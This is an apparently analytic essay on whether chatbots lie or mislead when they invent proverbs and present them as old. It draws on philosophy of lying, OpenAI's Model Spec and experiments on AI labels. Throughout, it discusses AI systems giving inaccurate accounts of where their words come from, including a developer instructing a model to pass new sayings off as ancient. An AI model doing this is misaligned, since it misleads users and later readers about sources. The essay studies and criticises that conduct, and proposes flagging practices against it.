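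Viebahn's test is whether the speaker could sincerely deny having made the claim. The doctor could truthfully reply that she never claimed the son was still alive, but the beggar couldn't sincerely reply that he never claimed to have a son. Like the beggar, someone who knowingly invents a saying and introduces it with "as the old proverb says" couldn't sincerely deny having claimed that there was such a proverb.

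Ordinary speakers seem to agree with Viebahn. In a study he reports, people rated questions with false presuppositions as lies about 90% of the time in seven of eight stories, even when they could choose "misleading" instead. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports similar judgements about commands, exclamations and wishes. But Cooney (2025) argues that this kind of research misconstrues presuppositions, and *Lies are assertions and presuppositions are not* (2024) is a reply to Viebahn.

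Whether Saul's definition counts a false presupposition as a lie depends on whether presuppositions are part of what a speaker says. Viebahn points out that counting all of them would make the definition too broad. Suppose you call Mary's partner "her husband" because the person you are talking to has just done so, although you know the couple aren't married. You are going along with a harmless mistake, and few people would call that a lie.

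A chatbot does something similar when a user asks what "the old proverb about the borrowed lamp" means and it replies that "the proverb" is about taking advice. The user introduced the false presupposition, so on Viebahn's account the chatbot may not be committed to it. But Mary's marital status was irrelevant to the conversation, whereas someone who asks about a proverb may well want to know whether it is real. Google's explanation of the badger idiom was misleading for this reason, even though users had supplied the phrase.

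### The five presentations compared

The table assumes that the writer knows the lamp sentence is new and isn't joking.

| Presentation | Claim about its origin | How the writer makes the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | Depends on the setting | By implication, if at all | Honest in the writer's own essay, misleading in a list of well-known proverbs |
| In the style of a proverb | It imitates a proverb | By stating it | Honest |
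| As the old proverb says | There is such a proverb, and it is old | By presupposing it | Misleading for Stokke, a lie for Viebahn |
| A Chinese proverb | It is a Chinese proverb | By stating it in shortened form | A lie |
| Marcus Aurelius | He said or wrote it | By stating it in shortened form | A lie |

"In the style of a proverb" is honest because it doesn't presuppose that anyone has ever used the line as a proverb.

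On Stokke's view, a writer who adds "(Chinese proverb)" after the sentence has lied, because they have in effect said "this is a Chinese proverb". Oddly, a writer who begins "As the old Chinese proverb says" has only misled, even though both versions leave readers with the same false belief. Whatever the right definition of lying, this difference seems too small to decide how a chatbot should behave.

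A chatbot could also lie about a saying's origin, not just mislead, without attaching any label to the saying. Stokke, in *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, argues that whether a speaker lies or merely misleads sometimes depends on the question under discussion. If a user asks for an old proverb about advice and the whole reply is "A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor," the reply is arguably short for a sentence that calls the saying an old proverb about advice.

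None of this applies if the audience shares the pretence. "As the old proverb says, he who microwaves fish at work eats alone" deceives nobody, because the microwave makes the joke obvious. The lamp sentence contains no such hint, so readers could recognise a pretence only from context, such as the request that led to the sentence.

### The argument that pastiche is exempt

A request is central to the main argument against flagging pastiche, which goes like this:

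1. Honesty governs sincere assertions.
2. A pastiche that the user asked for is not a sincere assertion.
3. So a pastiche that the user asked for needs no flag.

The comparison with fiction supports this argument. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* quotes the opening of a story by Jorge Luis Borges, whose narrator claims to have been a proconsul and a slave. Borges was neither, but nobody would call him a liar, because he wasn't claiming the sentence was true. Similarly, a user who asks for a made-up proverb by a medieval monk knows the monk is part of the fiction, and a note saying the proverb is new would only repeat what the user asked for.

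The first premise is too narrow. Few people would call the doctor honest, even though she asserted nothing false to the dying woman. A defender could broaden the premise to cover whatever a speaker sincerely conveys, including by implication and presupposition. The argument would still work, because a chatbot that invents a proverb on request isn't sincerely conveying anything about the proverb's age.

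The second premise is harder to apply, because users often ask for a proverb without asking for an invention:

| Request | Did the user ask for an invented saying? |
|---|---|
| "Make up a proverb about patience." | Yes |
| "Give me a proverb about patience." | Probably not, since most people would expect a real one |
| "Write a wedding toast with a proverb in it." | No. The user wants help with the wording, but the toast is a real speech to real guests |
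| "Write a story in which a grandmother quotes a proverb." | Unclear. The grandmother is fictional, but characters in stories often quote real proverbs |

The toast is the most troublesome of these cases. A chatbot might treat the whole text as pretence because writing a toast is a creative task, but a user who asks for creative writing isn't necessarily asking for invented facts. The user will believe the saying is an old proverb and present it to the guests as one.

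Even when a user clearly asks a chatbot to invent a proverb, the request covers only the proverb. If the chatbot then adds that villagers in Yunnan still use it, the user has no reason to think that claim is also invented.

### Readers who never saw the request

Suppose a user asks for a made-up proverb, gets the lamp sentence and posts it online. The argument shows that the chatbot didn't deceive the user, but people who see the post don't know about the request and could still be deceived. The conclusion that the pastiche needs no flag therefore requires a further premise, such as that a writer owes honesty only to the person who made the request.

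The traditional definition of lying gives this premise some support, because it requires a liar to be addressing somebody. Philosophers disagree even about eavesdroppers. If two criminals know the FBI is tapping their phone and discuss a fictitious pick-up, the traditional definition implies that they aren't lying to the agents, because they are speaking to each other. A stranger who reads the lamp sentence months later is further removed than the agents, so the chatbot probably isn't lying to them.

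But the criminals are plainly trying to deceive the agents, whether or not they are lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person can deceive someone they aren't addressing. So the stranger can't be dismissed just because the chatbot wasn't talking to them.

Fallis considers a related difficult case, in which an adult tells a tall tale to very young children, expecting them to take it seriously. The adult knows that the norm against saying false things is suspended, but the children don't. Fallis thinks this isn't a lie, but he offers a variant of his definition for people who disagree. The variant depends on whether the speaker believes that the audience believes the norm is in effect, so a pretence excuses a speaker only if the speaker thinks the audience knows it is a pretence.

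The Chief Seattle speech shows how an honest pastiche can mislead people who don't know its origin. Under the exemption argument, Ted Perry didn't need to tell the film's producers that the speech was invented, because they knew he had written the script. But without his credit, viewers didn't know this. Perry had expected them to see the credit, so he evidently thought that people other than the producers needed to know.

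A chatbot often has a similar clue about later readers. A user who asks for ten wise sayings for a Facebook page or a line for a poster is acting as a publisher, and the people who will see the page or poster are the real audience. A user who asks for a made-up proverb to settle a bet has given no such sign. The exemption weakens as a request points more clearly to readers who won't know that a saying is new, though whether a flag is the right remedy also depends on its drawbacks and whether it would reach those readers.

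### When the model doesn't know that the saying is new

The definitions of lying given by Fallis, Saul and Stokke all require the speaker to believe the statement is false. A chatbot may have no such belief about a saying it has just invented. Internal signs of memorisation can't show that it believes the saying is false, because they may look the same for an invented saying and a rare genuine proverb.

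Asking the model doesn't always settle the matter either. In the Persian test, rewording the question could reverse DeepSeek-V3's verdict on many of the fake sayings. If a person's answers changed that much, we would conclude they had no settled opinion.

A model that writes "As the old proverb says" calls the saying an old proverb before writing it. It may already have settled on a saying, particularly if it drafts its answer before replying. If it hasn't, there is no particular saying yet for it to have a belief about. A person who started this way and couldn't think of a proverb might stop and admit it, but a model is likely to continue with something that sounds right.

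Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement is true. Seana Shiffrin argues that people who are agnostic about claims but "nonetheless assert them without qualification tell lies". This is plausible for a best man who tells the guests that a line is old when he has no idea whether it is, but less so for a system that may have no beliefs at all. If it has none, it never believes its statements are true, so its innocent arithmetic mistakes would meet Carson's condition as easily as its invented proverbs.

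It therefore seems better to reserve the word "lie" for cases where there is evidence that the model treated the saying as new. For example, a model might write in its private reasoning that it can't recall a suitable proverb and will make one up, then tell the user that the saying is an old proverb.

A duty not to mislead can apply without any such evidence. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts, but "mislead" also covers false beliefs that a speaker causes by accident. Sometimes the accident is nobody's fault. If you mention a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, a friend may reasonably think you mean C. S. Lewis. In other cases the speaker was careless. Benj Edwards believed the words he quoted in Ars Technica were Scott Shambaugh's, so he wasn't lying, but as a reporter he was supposed to check the quotes.

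The careless cases break another of Grice's norms, that a speaker should "not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". A chatbot that neither recalls a saying nor finds it in a search lacks adequate evidence that it is an old proverb, so calling it one breaks the norm, whatever the chatbot does or doesn't believe.

Even if a duty makes no sense for a system that can't understand it, the company that trains the system can understand it. The company knows that its models sometimes invent proverbs, so it can foresee that users will read false claims about proverbs, even if it can't predict which ones.

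### Frankfurt on indifference to the truth

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have a view about the truth and speak against it, from people who don't care whether what they say is true. He thought this "indifference to how things really are" was the essence of bullshit, so a person can bullshit without believing that the statement is false. He later accepted that lying and bullshit can overlap, since an advertiser who says whatever sells may happen to know that it is false.

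*Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) describes an orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to seem patriotic. She believes the story is false, so she is lying. She is also bullshitting, because she would have told it for the same reason even if she had believed it.

Under their test, a speaker isn't guided by the truth if they would say the same thing for the same reasons whether they believed it or not. Louise, who wants to sell an umbrella, tells a traveller that it is always raining in Chicago at that time of year. She believes the opposite, but she would have said the same thing to make the sale even if she had believed it. Jerry avoids a dinner invitation by inventing a dinner with his mother. If he really had been seeing his mother, he would have said so because it was true. So Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only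 lying. Stokke and Fallis had earlier argued that liars like Louise aren't bullshitting, and they present the new view only as a possibility.

A model may have no reasons in the sense that Louise does, but researchers could still test whether its labels depend on the facts. They could collect sayings that a model used in its answers, check which were genuine, and compare how often it called each kind old:

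strength of the label = P(model calls it old | genuine) / P(model calls it old | invented)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model attaches the label "old" to 80% of the genuine proverbs it uses and 80% of the ones it invents. The label is then no evidence that a saying is genuine. If the model attaches it to only 8% of its inventions, the label is ten times as likely to appear on a genuine proverb as on an invented one, and a reader who began with even odds should be about 91% confident that a saying with the label is genuine.

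A ratio of 1 wouldn't prove indifference, because a careful speaker who knew nothing about proverbs could do as badly. But that speaker would often say "I think" or "I'm not sure". A model that attaches an uninformative label and never hedges is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind, at least in its effect on readers. Fixing the labels doesn't require knowing whether the model also has the attitude he described.

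### What OpenAI's Model Spec requires

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI adds that the document is partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

OpenAI tells its models, under the heading "Do not lie", not to mislead users, developers or third parties by default. The rule covers both intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It therefore treats "as the old proverb says" the same way whether the phrase is a lie, as it would be on Viebahn's view, or merely misleading. Models should also be forthright about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Someone who asked for an old proverb would probably be surprised to learn that the chatbot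 had just written it.

OpenAI allows for creative work in an example where a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics and the model supplies a false unemployment rate. OpenAI comments that "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". This standard is close to the second premise of the exemption argument, but it depends on what the user can reasonably expect rather than on whether the task is creative. It would excuse a proverb the user asked the model to make up, but probably not an invented proverb in a wedding toast.

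The comment mentions only the user's expectations. Later readers presumably count as third parties, whom the rule also protects, but OpenAI doesn't say how much a model should consider them when the user knows a text is invented.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberately" also leave a gap, because a model that doesn't register a saying as new isn't deliberately hiding anything. Other parts of the Spec help to fill it. OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and ranks possible answers from best to worst:

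confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

By this ranking, a chatbot that can't think of a real proverb should admit it rather than confidently present an invented one as old.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the case of proverbs. A user asks for a word's MD5 hash, a string of letters and digits that a computer calculates from the word. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate the hash. Similarly, a model could vouch for "Clothes make the man" but not for a line it doesn't recall. But no tool can prove that a proverb doesn't exist in the way that a tool can calculate any hash.

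OpenAI also tells models to leave out a detail if they are uncertain about it and it isn't essential. This would often solve the problem in an essay. The lamp sentence makes its point without "as the old proverb says", and dropping those words removes the false claim. But if the user asked for an old proverb, its age is essential, and the model would have to look for a real one or say it can't vouch for the line.

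These quotations come from an earlier version of the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help a user who asks what a nonexistent proverb means. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In the earlier version, the rule against lying is a default that developers can override with explicit instructions. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4, and when a user asks, Fred says it isn't sure. By the same logic, the maker of a daily wisdom app could instruct a model to present new sayings as ancient ones. Calling the app "Ancient Wisdom" wouldn't count as an explicit instruction. OpenAI warns that developers who use a model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but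 the app's readers wouldn't see the instruction or the policy when they read the saying of the day.

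## Whether models should flag the sayings they invent

Readers of a daily wisdom app can't see the instructions behind it, so only a note on the saying itself could tell them that it is new. The argument for adding such a flag has four premises:

1. People copy sayings without the text around them.
2. A false source misleads some of the people who read it.
3. A flag added when the model writes the saying prevents some of this.
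4. A flag costs little.

So models should flag the sayings they invent.

The histories of "Desiderata" and the Chief Seattle speech support the first premise, which few people would dispute. The second premise doesn't lead directly to the conclusion. A model could avoid false sources by never making one up, and a new saying with no source would mislead few people at first. The case for flagging the saying depends on what people do with it later. The golf joke, for example, had no named author in 1913, but by 1948 people were crediting it to Mark Twain.

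The argument also doesn't say how much a flag prevents or how little it costs. For any one reader, a flag is worth adding if:

p × e × h > c

Here p is the chance that the reader would mistake the saying for a real one without a flag, e is the chance that the flag prevents this, h is the harm the mistake would do, and c is the harm the flag itself does. Nobody can estimate all four reliably, but they clearly differ between a novel and a poster.

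### What a label changes

Several experiments have tested whether labels make AI-written text less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change how much the messages shifted support, how accurate people thought they were, or whether people would share them.

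This result is less discouraging for flags on proverbs, which should correct a belief about where the words came from. The labels did that well. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message. Without a label, 31% thought so and 39% thought a human had written it.

To have an effect, a label has to give people information they don't already have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade people and hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In every group, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the plain label gave them almost no new information.

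Someone who asks a chatbot for a proverb is in the same position. They know an AI is answering, but they don't know whether the proverb is new, so an "AI-generated" label would be almost useless to them. They would learn what they need from a note such as "I made this proverb up."

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot that flatters its users. A plain AI label did not change how people perceived the chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in it (d of up to 0.18) but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

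Other experiments have found that AI labels do lower readers' opinion of a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. When a line at the end said that ChatGPT had generated it, people rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less interested in the policy, but not less supportive of it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI, and another in which the label had little effect.

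None of these experiments used proverbs. A policy message gives reasons that readers can judge for themselves, but a proverb usually gives none, so its supposed origin could matter more. News headlines are closer in length to sayings. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. A flag on an essay should therefore identify the sentence it applies to, or readers may think the model invented everything.

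### Flags that get lost

One objection to the third premise is that people will drop the flag as easily as they drop an author's name. Some won't notice it at all. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 300 readers a 200-word story, with an author line above it for only some of them. Afterwards, 43 readers couldn't correctly say what they had been told about the author, although 42 of those 43 had understood the story.

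Suppose 86% of users take in a flag, and each person who copies the saying has a 0.9 probability of keeping the flag, the illustrative figure used earlier for source lines. Then 77% of first posts would carry the flag, but only about half would by the fifth copy.

Users may also have a reason to remove the flag. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their audience's trust. A best man, for example, may not want to tell guests that a chatbot helped with his speech.

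But losing a flag leaves later readers no worse off than if there had never been one, and by then the flag may already have served its main purpose. The user who first posts the saying is the person most likely to see the flag and best able to stop a false source from being attached. If the post says that a chatbot made up the line, people and AI tools that later search for the saying can find an accurate account of its origin.

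A flag is more likely to stay with an invented saying when both are in the same sentence. Anyone who copies or reads aloud the whole sentence "There ought to be a proverb that a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor" also repeats the words that show it isn't an existing proverb. People can still cut those words deliberately, but they are less likely to lose them by accident than they are to lose a note at the bottom of the page.

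### When only some sayings carry a flag

Flags could make unflagged inventions more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this problem with political headlines. In their second study, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. For another group, the researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. That group would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, even though the researchers had explained that some unstamped headlines had not been checked.

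A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. They were slightly less willing to share an unstamped headline than people who saw no labels, because a missing stamp no longer suggested that somebody had checked the story.

The same inference is partly reasonable for sayings. Suppose a share s of the sayings in a list are genuine, and the model flags a share c of its inventions and none of the genuine ones. Then:

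P(genuine | no flag) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

If half the sayings a model produces are genuine and it flags 80% of the ones it invents, an unflagged saying has an 83% chance of being genuine. If the model flags only 30%, that chance is 59%, and a reader who expects it to flag 80% will trust the unflagged sayings too much.

The comparison with headlines is limited because labeling a proverb "new" doesn't criticize it the way labeling a story "FALSE" does. People also tend to see sayings one at a time, with no flagged examples nearby, so the problem mainly affects lists and apps.

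A mixed list could also make readers unfairly suspicious of the flagged lines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only among people who believed they were seeing both AI and human writing.

The "TRUE" stamps suggest citing sources for the genuine sayings. "An axe in the house saves the carpenter (Schiller, *Wilhelm Tell*)" gives readers more information than the absence of a flag could, and they can check it.

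### Readers who don't mind where a saying comes from

Some people think the truth of a saying matters more than its source. Colligan, in *Did the Stoics Really Say That?*, examines false quotations that circulate among people interested in Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that Marcus Aurelius followed. He concedes at the end that such lines may still be true and helpful, and quotes the Stoic writer Seneca's view that truth is open to everyone.

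His best example shows why the source can matter anyway. The popular line "Everything we hear is an opinion, not a fact" is not by Marcus Aurelius, and O'Rourke (2019), in *No, Marcus Aurelius didn’t say this about opinions and facts*, rated the attribution false for PolitiFact. Taken literally, the line means that no view is more correct than any other. The Stoics believed that reason could separate right judgements from wrong ones, so a newcomer who trusts the attribution learns nearly the opposite of their philosophy. Attributing the lamp sentence to Marcus Aurelius would do less damage, because that sentence doesn't contradict anything specific.

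Readers also seem to care where writing comes from. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it.

Readers who aren't told who wrote something form their own view. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. For every extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it, and this was equally true of the AI's poems. If sayings work the same way, readers will be most likely to credit a person with the invented sayings they like best.

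People who don't care can skip a short note. People who do care usually have no other way to find out.

### What a flag costs

The experiments on creative writing also show that readers rate writing lower when it is flagged as AI-generated. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average drop of 6.2%. The researchers tried presenting the writing as a collaboration and making the AI seem more human, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. They finished collecting data in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

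Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for naming Claude as the author. On a seven-point scale, their stories averaged 4.72 under a human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author. With 254 people in the main analysis, the study could easily have missed a small difference in ratings. People did think the supposed human had spent far longer on the story, typically about 148 minutes compared with six for Claude.

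When a flag makes readers appreciate a saying less, the drop is sometimes justified. Someone who admires a saying because generations of villagers have used it is admiring something an invented one doesn't have, and a flag only corrects the mistake. But a reader who dislikes machines will like the writing less for a reason unrelated to its quality. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* links the lower ratings to a loss of perceived authenticity when people think AI was involved. Calling a proverb "a new saying" can avoid some of that effect because it gives the relevant fact without mentioning AI.

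A flag can also interrupt the writing. A footnote in a ghost story or a disclaimer in a toast would annoy people who have no use for it. The model can usually avoid this by putting the flag in its message to the user, outside the requested text.

European guidance on AI labels is similarly flexible. The European Commission's code of practice describes separate arrangements for artistic, satirical and fictional works. Creatives Unite's *Brussels Tightens AI Labelling Rules as Deadline Looms for Tech Industry* reports that a draft asked for labels on such works that wouldn't spoil people's enjoyment. These provisions would rarely apply to a proverb, but it makes sense to put a proverb's label where it won't spoil the enjoyment either.

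### Human writers and the scale of a model

Asking models to flag the sayings they invent usually holds them to a standard people already apply to each other, even though human writers often invent sayings and rarely flag them. An essayist who coins a maxim under her own name doesn't need to flag it, because readers will assume it is hers. But if a friend asks her for a real proverb and she makes one up, she should say so.

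A stricter rule might be justified for models because they write so much. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that AI can be held to more precise standards of truthfulness than humans because of differences between them, and that early standards matter because AI systems may come to make far more statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model to have. A passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, bases the importance of honesty partly on human ethics and partly on Claude's position and influence in society.

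The number of sayings a chatbot invents isn't by itself a reason to flag them. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests for proverbs a month and invents one answer in fifty. It then produces 20,000 new proverbs, while the best man produces one. But the total burden of flagging grows in the same proportion, so if a flag isn't worth adding for a typical reader, it isn't worth adding for all of them.

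A better reason for strictness is that models repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers centred on the idea that time is a river. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

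If a model gives many users the same invented proverb, they may post it in different countries and months. Whiting told scholars to look for scattered uses like these in a real proverb, but a model could cause them without anyone intending it.

How often this happens is uncertain. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the claim that the answers about time fall into two groups. It also finds that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas pass Jiang and colleagues' similarity threshold. The evidence from the identical mottos doesn't depend on that threshold, but the mottos came from two closely related models.

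Because one model serves many users, a company can also test how it introduces invented sayings and correct the habit for all of them at once, which nobody can do for human speakers. This is a reason to expect models to be more reliable than people at avoiding false attributions, but it does not justify flagging invented sayings in fiction.

### Four possible rules

A company could train its model to flag every saying it invents. The rule is simple and doesn't require predicting what readers will think. But it would produce many pointless notices, and it works only if the model can distinguish new sayings from existing ones. If the model flagged a rare Slovene proverb as its own invention, the notice would deny credit to the people who coined it.

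Another rule is to flag an invented saying only when a reader could mistake it for a real one. This avoids most of the clutter, but it relies on the model's judgement about readers, including people who will see the saying outside the conversation. When the model isn't sure whether a saying is new, it should mention that uncertainty in the flag.

The company could instead forbid the model from inventing sources, without requiring it to flag the sayings it invents. The model could then never write "as the old proverb says" before a line it had made up. This rule takes almost no effort to follow, since a model that is unsure where a saying comes from can leave the source out. However, the rule needs an exception for fiction, and it fails when leaving the source out is misleading. If a user asks for a traditional proverb and the model replies with only a line it invented, the reply implies that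 the line is traditional.

The last option is to leave the decision to users, who know their audience and are responsible for what they publish. But users can't decide whether to tell wedding guests that a proverb is new if the model hasn't flagged it.

The table shows what the first three rules would require if the model has invented the saying. Leaving it to the user never requires a flag.

| Request | Flag every invention | Flag if a reader could take it for real | Never invent a source |
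|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding toast with a proverb in it | Flag | Flag | No flag, but the toast can't call the line old |
| A proverb for an imaginary people in a novel | Flag | No flag | No flag, if the rule exempts fiction |
| "Give me an African proverb about patience" | Flag | Flag | The model can't call the line African |
| A "Marcus Aurelius" line for a poster | Flag | Flag | No flag, but his name can't appear |
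| A thousand daily quotations for an app | Flag each one | Flag each one | No flags, but no false names |
| A proverb added unasked to the model's advice | Flag | Only if the wording suggests a real proverb | No flag, but the model can't call it a proverb |

The ban on invented sources works well as a minimum, and the rule about what readers could believe covers most of the cases the ban misses. Flagging every invented saying adds little beyond notices to novelists who already know the sayings are invented.

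### The six requests

For the wedding toast, the model should first look for a genuine proverb that fits. If it uses the lamp sentence instead, the guests will hear only the toast, so the honest wording has to be in the speech:

> There ought to be a proverb that a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.

The best man also needs a note after the toast, in case he rewrites that sentence:

> I made up the line about the lamp, so please don't introduce it as an old proverb.

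The model doesn't need to flag a proverb it invents for the novelist, because she asked for an invention and her readers will know that the people in the book are imaginary. Anthropic calls such statements, which both sides understand aren't the speaker's own claims, "performative assertions", according to thezvi. If the model borrows a real saying, such as a line from Schiller, it should tell the novelist, who may not want it in an imaginary culture. The model would also need to flag an invented proverb if the novel were about a real people, because readers might take it for part of that people's culture.

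The request for an African proverb is the hardest to answer well. In 2016 Senator Cory Booker told the Democratic National Convention that "If you want to go fast, go alone" was part of an African saying. NPR reporters tried to trace the saying and failed (GBH, 2016). Johnnetta Cole, then director of the Smithsonian's National Museum of African Art, believed it was African but couldn't link it to a particular people. She advised speakers to name the country or, better, the people, such as the Maasai of Kenya.

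The saying may well be African. Popik's *If you want to go fast, go alone* lists one book that calls it Rwandan and another, an African reading of the biblical Book of Proverbs, that prints a version in an African language. But "African" is too vague to help anyone check the origin. Cole's advice would make an honest answer easier to verify but an invented one more convincing, so a model that doesn't know where a saying comes from shouldn't add "Maasai" to follow it.

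Models also have trouble finding the right proverb. In *WISDOM*, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a proverb in one language and asked for an established proverb with the same meaning in another. GPT-5.4 scored best, giving the exact proverb the researchers had recorded 1.4% of the time. The scoring was strict, since another genuine proverb, or the same one in slightly different words, counted as a miss. Even so, the researchers conclude that models often fail to find the proverb people actually use. Their collection includes North African Arabic but no languages from south of the Sahara, where models may do no better.

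If a search finds nothing suitable, the model could answer:

> I can't find a proverb about patience that I can trace to a particular African people. I could write a new saying, but it wouldn't be African.

For the Marcus Aurelius poster, the best answer is a real passage from the *Meditations*, with its book and section number and the translator's name. If the user wants an imitation, a flag on the poster could backfire. Someone may shorten "in the style of Marcus Aurelius" to "Marcus Aurelius", and the flag will have supplied the false name. It is safer to leave his name off the poster and tell the user why:

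> I wrote this in the style of Marcus Aurelius, but he never said it. Please leave his name and picture off the poster.

A picture can also work as an attribution. One of the false quotations Colligan discusses appeared beside a portrait of the wrong emperor, Caracalla, who was also given the name Marcus Aurelius. Even readers who recognised neither emperor would have assumed that an ancient Roman said it.

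The developer who asked for a thousand daily quotations wants existing lines, so the model should supply as many as it can source, even if there are only 300. Errors persist in such collections, as with the line about opinions and facts. Stoic (2023), the website of a journalling app, credited it to Marcus Aurelius in January 2023, more than three years after PolitiFact had rated the attribution false, and did so again that April.

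If the developer agrees to include inventions, a single warning at the top of the file won't reach people who see one line a day. Each saying needs its own source field, which the app should display:

> New saying, written by an AI model in 2026. No earlier source known.

Genuine quotations need their sources in the place where invented ones carry a flag, so that readers don't have to guess what a missing flag means. Some errors will still remain. If half of 1,000 lines are inventions and the model flags 95% of those, the 525 unflagged lines will include 25 inventions.

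The developer should also hide the flags from any AI tool that picks the best lines. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that AI models judged literary passages less favourably when a label credited them to AI, whichever model had written them. If the tool saw the flags, it could therefore favour the inventions that the first model had failed to flag.

The proverb a model adds to its own advice is the easiest case. Nobody asked for a proverb, so the model can give the advice plainly or use the lamp sentence as its own remark, without quotation marks or a mention of tradition. If it wants the sentence to stand out as a saying, a few words are enough:

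> Here's a saying I just made up: a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.

"To coin a phrase" would be a poor way to flag an invented saying. English speakers often use it jokingly before a cliché, so some readers would think the saying is already well known, even though the words suggest that it is new.
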